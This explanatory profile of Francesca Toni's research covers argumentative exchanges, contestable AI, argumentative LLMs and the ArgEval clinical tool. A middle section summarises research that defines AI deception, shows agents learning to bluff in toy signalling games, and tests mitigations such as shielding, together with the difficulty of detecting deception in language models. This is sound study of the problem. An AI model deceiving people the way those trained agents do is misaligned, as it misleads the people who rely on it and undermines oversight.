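Rago and colleagues tested these exchanges in simulation, with no human participants. For each run they generated a random graph of 30 arguments. Two agents, a "machine" and a "human", each received 15 of these arguments with random scores, and one of four gradual semantics picked at random. They kept only pairs of agents that disagreed, and ran 1,000 exchanges for each set-up.

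They compared three ways of choosing what to contribute. A shallow agent presents its strongest direct arguments about the claim all at once, as most explanation methods do. A greedy agent contributes its strongest relevant argument at each turn, from any depth in the graph. A counterfactual agent contributes whichever argument it expects to move the claim furthest, as in option B. To imitate confirmation bias, the researchers lowered the human's scores for new arguments by a fixed amount, 0.2 in all but the first row below. The last column multiplies the paper's resolution rate by the share of resolved exchanges in which the human ended up with the machine's original view.

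| Machine | Human | Machine's score for new arguments | Exchanges resolved | Human persuaded, as a share of all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to 4 arguments | Silent, no bias | – | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Shallow, up to 4 arguments | Silent | – | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Greedy | Counterfactual | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% |
| Greedy | Counterfactual | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% |
| Greedy | Counterfactual | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% |
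| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% |

A one-off explanation rarely settled a disagreement. Adding direct arguments helped only up to three, and confirmation bias made agreement less likely. Back-and-forth exchanges settled more disagreements, partly because the machine could present more arguments. When the researchers limited the greedy machine to three arguments, its advantage over the shallow one was no longer statistically significant.

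Agreement rose from 18.8% to 55.5% because the machine was set to trust the human more, but the human was persuaded slightly less often. Whether this is an improvement depends on who was right, which the simulation doesn't define. A medical system that accepted every confident objection would resolve many disagreements but be dangerous. The counterfactual strategy is a more convincing success because it raised both agreement and persuasion at the same level of trust.

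Two of the assumptions would be hard to meet with real users: that both agents are truthful, and that they never dispute whether one argument attacks or supports another. People often dispute this, for example when one thinks a film's budget has nothing to do with its quality.

### Does the graph describe the model?

The exchanges also rely on the machine's graph being an accurate account of the model. Suppose a network rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the graph gives low income as the reason. The applicant could win the argument about income without addressing the real reason for the rejection. An inaccurate graph may be worse than none, because it can lead people to contest the wrong reason.

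The group responds by measuring faithfulness in two ways. The first is whether the graph gives the same outputs as the model for the same inputs. This isn't enough, because two quite different calculations can agree on every case tested. The second measure is structural, and requires that the parts of the graph correspond to what the parts of the model do. Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had already evaluated their explanations for what they called deep-fidelity in *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020), and ADIX adopted both requirements.

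This is the right standard, but clustering makes it hard to meet, because using fewer clusters makes a graph easier to read but discards more of what the individual neurons do. Researchers were still working on the problem when *ILLC* (2025) proposed a way to improve SpArX's structural faithfulness. Albini and colleagues also found that people understood their explanations and that the explanations matched people's own judgement. This match is welcome, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a network may have reached its answer in a way no person would.

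Feedback was the least developed part of ADIX. In September 2024 the team was still working on the wrappers, which would sit around a model and adjust its later outputs without changing the model. According to CORDIS, the wrappers were designed this way because users' feedback may contain biases and errors, which data analysts need a chance to correct. By then the team had run a user study on explanations for QCancer, a cancer-risk tool, and had worked with chest radiographs, contract cases and data on reoffending. It had not yet completed case studies that combined all three parts.

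### Defining deception

Argumentative exchanges assume that the participants are honest. In 2023 Toni studied deception by AI systems in "Honesty Is the Best Policy: Defining and Mitigating AI Deception", written with Francis Rhys Ward, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt. They started from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. To apply it to machines, they needed definitions of belief and intention that a researcher could test from behaviour alone.

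They defined both in structural causal games. Such a game is a diagram of chance events, the decisions of each player and the payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what and what each player can observe. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a follow-up without Toni, restate the definitions:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
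- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch.
- An agent deceives a target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the agent does not believe it.

Their example is a war game in which a signaller, strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, either defends or retreats. The target sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

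A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness and scores 1. If it defends, the target assumes it is strong and leaves it alone, so the signaller scores 2. The best policy is therefore to defend every time.

When the signaller is weak, this policy meets the definition of deception. The target acts as it would if it had seen a strong opponent, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, because it would retreat and collect 3 points if the target were certain never to attack. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether or not it was strong.

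By the same test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its own weakness. The definition still covers the bluff because it doesn't require the deceiver to believe the truth. This is useful for AI because the definition also covers a system that produces whatever works, regardless of whether it is true. More debatably, the definition requires the agent to intend the target's decision, while the philosophical definition requires it to intend the false belief. An agent that wants a sale and misleads the buyer only as a side effect could therefore count as a deceiver.

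### Training agents not to deceive

One remedy is to train the agent with path-specific objectives, which remove its incentive to deceive. In the war game, the trainer cuts the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision. The signaller can then earn only the point for the action that suits it, so it learns to retreat when weak. However, an agent trained this way does not learn to influence people at all, even by teaching or coordinating with them.

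Sahbane and colleagues built a second game to show the drawback of cutting the arrow. The signaller sees a number from 0 to 2, and the target bets on what it is. The signaller usually earns points when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more from a particular wrong bet. Because it earns points only through the target's bet, it has nothing to learn from when the arrow is cut.

They proposed shielding instead. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. When it finds a higher-scoring policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation, and the agent adopts the new policy only if the check finds none. Agents trained without either method learned to deceive in both games. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, while path-specific objectives did so only in the war game.

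These are toy results, as Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge. Each game lasts one round, the target's policy is fixed, and there are few enough situations for the program to check them all. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from, and getting one is much of the problem for a language model.

### Can anyone test a language model for belief?

A behavioural definition seems to suit language models, because a researcher can change a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend tests of this kind but doubt that they will always be conclusive. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be manipulating its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. A model trained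 to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably also learned a habit, rather than a way to manipulate people. Prompts can also confound the test, because one meant to make a model lie may lead it to play a role or change what it believes.

A model's own account is even weaker evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes asking a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When asked for the number later, it may answer 7. But if every step before that answer is deterministic, repeated games are in the same state until the model answers, yet they can end in different numbers. So the model can't have settled on 7 beforehand in one game and on 3 in another. Shkolnikov did find, in experiments on two families of open models, that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

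So a researcher can test for belief and intention in the behavioural sense if the experiment fixes the statement, the alternatives and what each party knows. An ordinary conversation fixes none of these, and a single misleading reply is poor evidence of belief or intention.

Later researchers disagree about the definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, draw on it because it covers deception by true statements. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites the 2023 paper but leaves intention out, on the grounds that the field has not settled whether language models have intentions.

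## Contestable AI, language models and present roles, 2024 to 2026

Toni had planned ADIX so that people could challenge a machine's explanations. If the person is right, the machine should also change its decision. In 2024 she and twelve other members of CLArg set out what this would take in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people the right "to contest the decision" for some automated decisions. An explanation alone doesn't satisfy that right, because a bank can explain a refusal in full and still not reconsider it.

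According to Leofante and colleagues, a contestable system requires:

- explanations of its outputs or its reasoning;
- grounds, meaning the contester's reasons for objecting;
- interaction, so that the two sides can exchange explanations and objections;
- redress, meaning that the system revises its decision or its reasoning when an objection succeeds.

### What a rejected applicant can dispute

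Their example is a bank that decides on loans by three rules, which look like this as a logic program:

```
continuous_employment  if  employed and not career_breaks
loan                   if  continuous_employment
no_loan                if  not continuous_employment
```

Suppose a loan applicant has a job but once took parental leave, which the bank records as a career break. The computer cannot prove that her employment was continuous, so it refuses the loan.

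She can dispute the refusal itself without, strictly, needing an explanation. She can also dispute the reasoning in her case by arguing that parental leave shouldn't count against her, but only if she can see the rules. A regulator who knows nothing about her case can dispute the whole model because its definition of continuous employment disadvantages parents. Redress might then mean adding an exception for parental leave to the first rule.

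Common explanation methods would help her less. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, would show her that the career break mattered but not how the bank used it. A counterfactual explanation would show her that she would have got the loan without the break. That is useful to someone who can change their circumstances, but it treats the bank's decision as correct.

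Leofante and colleagues also compare contestability with corrigibility, the AI safety problem of building systems that accept correction from their overseers. They regard corrigibility as a narrow form of contestability because it concerns systems with incentives to manipulate people or ignore instructions. The bank's rules also need correcting, although they have no such incentives.

### Does contestable AI need argumentation?

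The case for argumentation is that one representation can meet all four requirements. The graph of arguments serves as the explanation for the decision, the applicant's objection is added as an attack on one of the arguments, and the computer recalculates whether the refusal still stands. Researchers had already developed many of the parts, including methods for revising a set of arguments and the argumentative exchanges that Toni published with Rago and Li in 2023.

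"Needs" is still too strong a word in the title "Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation". People contested decisions long before computational argumentation existed, by asking for a review or appealing to a tribunal. The GDPR clause that Leofante and colleagues quote also gives people a right to human intervention, and a human reviewer can overturn a loan refusal without argumentation software. Their own survey of earlier work covers representatives who contest on someone's behalf, group actions and third-party oversight.

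Even technical redress does not always require argumentation. In FIND, a method Toni published with Lertvittayakumjorn and Specia in 2020, users see word clouds showing what individual neurons in a text classifier respond to. They disable the neurons they object to, and further training adjusts the model to work without them.

For most of the paper, Leofante and colleagues make the weaker claim that argumentation is "ideally suited" to making AI contestable. They concede that other logical techniques could help with parts of this, and that complete systems will take considerable engineering. The weaker claim is plausible, because a visible rule lets people find and fix a fault that affects many decisions, while a successful appeal usually corrects only one. But somebody still has to decide whether parental leave should count, since no argumentation semantics can settle that question.

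### Arguments from a language model

Toni had been asking for years where argumentation frameworks come from. Large language models offered a new answer, since they can write arguments about almost anything. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced the argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM. All six authors, including Toni, were in Imperial's Department of Computing, and they presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2025. An ArgLLM checks a claim in three steps:

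1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt allows it to decline if it has no convincing argument.
2. A second prompt asks for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. These figures become the starting scores.
3. A gradual semantics, usually DF-QuAD, computes the claim's final strength. Above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

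In a deeper version, the model also writes one argument for and one against each of the first two arguments. The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. Asked directly, the open model Mixtral answered that this was false. As an ArgLLM, it scored the supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, at 0.85 and the attacking argument, that precise historical records were lacking, at 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". Under DF-QuAD, a neutral starting score would have produced only 0.575, so the claim seems to have started at about 0.7, which would have passed the threshold without any arguments.

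Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They adapted the claims from existing question sets about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), problems that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical board exams (MedClaim). The baselines were a direct question, a request for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table averages the results over seven language models.

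| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, 2 arguments | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, 6 arguments | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| ArgLLM, model's own start, 2 arguments | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| ArgLLM, model's own start, 6 arguments | 73% | 65% | 58% |

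Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought. This is fair for the versions that start from the model's own confidence, though they trail by about four points on medical claims. Those versions do about as well as asking the model for a confidence score, so the arguments added little accuracy. With a neutral start, where the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy fell by several points. The larger GPT-4o showed the same pattern on MedClaim, scoring 85% when asked directly, 83% with the best ArgLLM and 76% with the best one that had a neutral start. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write and score arguments better. On this evidence, the reason to use an ArgLLM is that people can inspect and correct it.

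### Overturning a verdict

Take a claim with a starting score of 0.5, an attacker of strength 0.6 and a supporter of strength 0.8. The verdict is "true". A user then notices that the supporting argument relies on a discredited source, and cuts its score to 0.3:

```
before:  0.5 + (1 − 0.5)·(0.8 − 0.6)  =  0.60   true
after:   0.5 − 0.5·(0.6 − 0.3)        =  0.35   false
```

In the paper's example, Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false because of an attacking argument that it scored at 0.9. A user spotted a fallacy in the argument and lowered the score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true".

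Users can also tell a chatbot that it is wrong, but they cannot predict how it will respond. By contrast, Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument for a claim, or adding a new one, cannot lower the claim's strength. Likewise, raising the score of an argument against the claim, or adding a new one, cannot increase the claim's strength.

The correction may have no effect, though. If the claim had a second supporter of strength 1, the supporters' combined strength would still be 1 after the first was cut from 0.8 to 0.3. Another gradual semantics, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter versions of the guarantee.

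The guarantee also holds when the user is wrong, so someone who is mistaken or lying can overturn a correct verdict just as easily. In the 2024 position paper, redress follows only when an objection succeeds, so somebody has to assess the grounds, whereas an ArgLLM accepts every edit. That suits an analyst checking a claim for her own use, but a bank could hardly let applicants set the scores on their own loan applications.

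### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation, and it is faithful with respect to the verdict, which is calculated from the graph alone. Anyone who has the graph can repeat the calculation and get the same result. With chain of thought, by contrast, a model's answer may not depend on the steps it wrote down.

The model generated both arguments, and scored one 0.85 and the other 0.70, by the same opaque process that produces a chain of thought. If it gives higher scores to arguments that resemble text common in its training data, the graph will show the inflated score but not its cause. SpArX, the group's earlier method, tries to represent what happens inside a network, whereas an ArgLLM's graph represents a calculation that begins after the network has finished. A user can therefore check how the verdict follows from the scores, but has to judge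 independently whether the scores are reasonable.

### From one case to a whole policy

ArgLLMs became a public web tool in 2026, described in *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026). Users type a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and see the arguments as a tree. They can change a score with a slider, add their own arguments, object through a chat window or upload PDFs for the model to draw on. The tool works only with OpenAI's models and handles one claim and one user at a time.

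Dejl, Gorur and Toni limit the tree to two layers to avoid overloading people. But a user who chooses the maximum of four supporters and four attackers for each argument still gets 72 arguments about a single claim, more than most people would check.

Corrections in ArgLLM-App also apply only to the claim at hand, so someone has to correct the model again if it makes the same mistake about another claim. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this with a system called ArgEval in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. Their test case was glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Williams works in Imperial's Department of Surgery and Cancer.

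Before ArgEval receives a patient's description, it uses a language model to list the possible treatments from the clinical guidelines and build a general graph of arguments for each. Every argument has a condition, such as applying only to patients below a certain level of fitness. When a description arrives, the language model extracts the relevant details, and the program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet. DF-QuAD then scores each treatment. In 2018, Toni had described a similar plan for ROAD2H to turn treatment guidelines into ABA programs.

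All patients share the general graphs, so a correction made for one patient applies to every later patient who meets the same conditions. Dejl and Toni call this global contestability. In the loan example, it would mean changing the bank's rule rather than just granting one applicant's appeal.

The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, the systems scored nine treatments from 0 to 1. The correct labels came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped to write. The baselines were a language model that scored each treatment directly and a version of ArgLLMs adapted to the task.

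| Method | Scores matching the label, gpt-oss-20b | Scores matching the label, Qwen3-30B | Text generated, millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLMs, 4 variants | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, 8 variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

The best ArgEval variant narrowly beat everything else and generated far less text. But performance varies so much between variants that a hospital would need labelled cases to find a good one. Variants that used the model's own starting score for a treatment did especially badly, although the same choice had helped ArgLLMs. Dejl and colleagues suggest this is because ArgEval sets the starting score before it processes the patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular patient.

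The measure is also lenient. A "recommended" label matches any score from 0.5 to 1, and a "not recommended" label any score from 0 to 0.5, so a system that scored every treatment exactly 0.5 could match every label. Because the scores are also meant to help doctors rank the treatments, the researchers measured each system's ranking, and the best ArgEval variant also did well on that.

To test contestation, they took a middling variant that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected its recommendations for one patient. The variant had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about the radiotherapy and reworded two descriptions so that the language model would recognise a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason not to operate. The match rate across all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, level with the language model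 alone.

This is good evidence that a correction spreads, but weaker evidence that corrections by doctors would improve care, because the researchers chose the variant and the changes themselves, and a third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus. A mistaken correction would spread in the same way, so a hospital would have to control who could change the general graphs.

### Trust, explanation and regulation

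Toni writes in her Imperial profile that she wants explanations to engage people and "make them trust the methods' outputs". In the abstract of a February 2025 talk in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Generative AI and the Future of Research Speaker Series*, she put more weight on correction. She argued that systems that check facts or detect scientific fraud should assess people's objections and revise their decisions when an objection succeeds. She also called explainability crucial to safe and trustworthy AI, given the scope for misinformation, hallucinations and malicious behaviour.

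Toni is third author of *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by four researchers at four universities. They call for AI that reasons with people instead of for them. They warn against both over-reliance and needless scepticism, and ask whether inspecting a machine's arguments takes longer than doing the work alone and whether people can find the mistakes. The ArgLLM and ArgEval papers leave studies with users to future work.

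Toni's position on regulation appears mainly in the 2024 paper. She and her co-authors cite the GDPR, the OECD's AI principles and the British government's regulatory framework as reasons to build contestable systems. They propose technical ways to meet such requirements and do not campaign for new laws.

### Posts, honours and funding

Francesca Toni is Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London, according to an undated staff page, and Deputy Head of the Department of Computing, according to another undated Imperial profile. By February 2025 she was a fellow of EurAI, the European association for artificial intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected her a fellow in 2026 for her work on "computational argumentation and its use towards explainable AI".

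Toni is a trustee of IJCAI, which runs one of the main international AI conferences. IJCAI's *Current Trustees* lists her term as 2023 to 2028, and its *Future Conferences* lists her as conference chair of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a joint meeting with the European AI conference scheduled for Bremen from 15 to 21 August.

In February 2025, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences listed Toni as a board member of KR Inc., which runs the knowledge representation conference whose programme she chaired in 2018. It also listed her as an associate editor of the *Artificial Intelligence* journal, an editorial advisor to *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming* and a member of the editorial board of *Argument and Computation*. Her homepage, last updated in May 2024, also lists her as the editor responsible for argumentation at the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, which published her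 survey of abduction in 1992.

Her research chair was originally due to end in September 2025 and ADIX in September 2026, and both dates have passed. The latest dated page that lists the chair is the Illinois page from February 2025, and Imperial's staff page does not list it. The staff page still lists ADIX, and the ArgLLM-App and ArgEval papers acknowledge its funding in 2026, but this does not show that the grant was extended. The ArgEval paper also acknowledges a newer EPSRC grant to Toni, NeSy-Debates.

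Toni still works on assumption-based argumentation, a subject of her early research. Imperial College London's *Papers from the Department of Computing accepted at AAAI 2026* includes one by Gehlot, Rapberger, Russo and Toni that applies graph neural networks to this form of argumentation.
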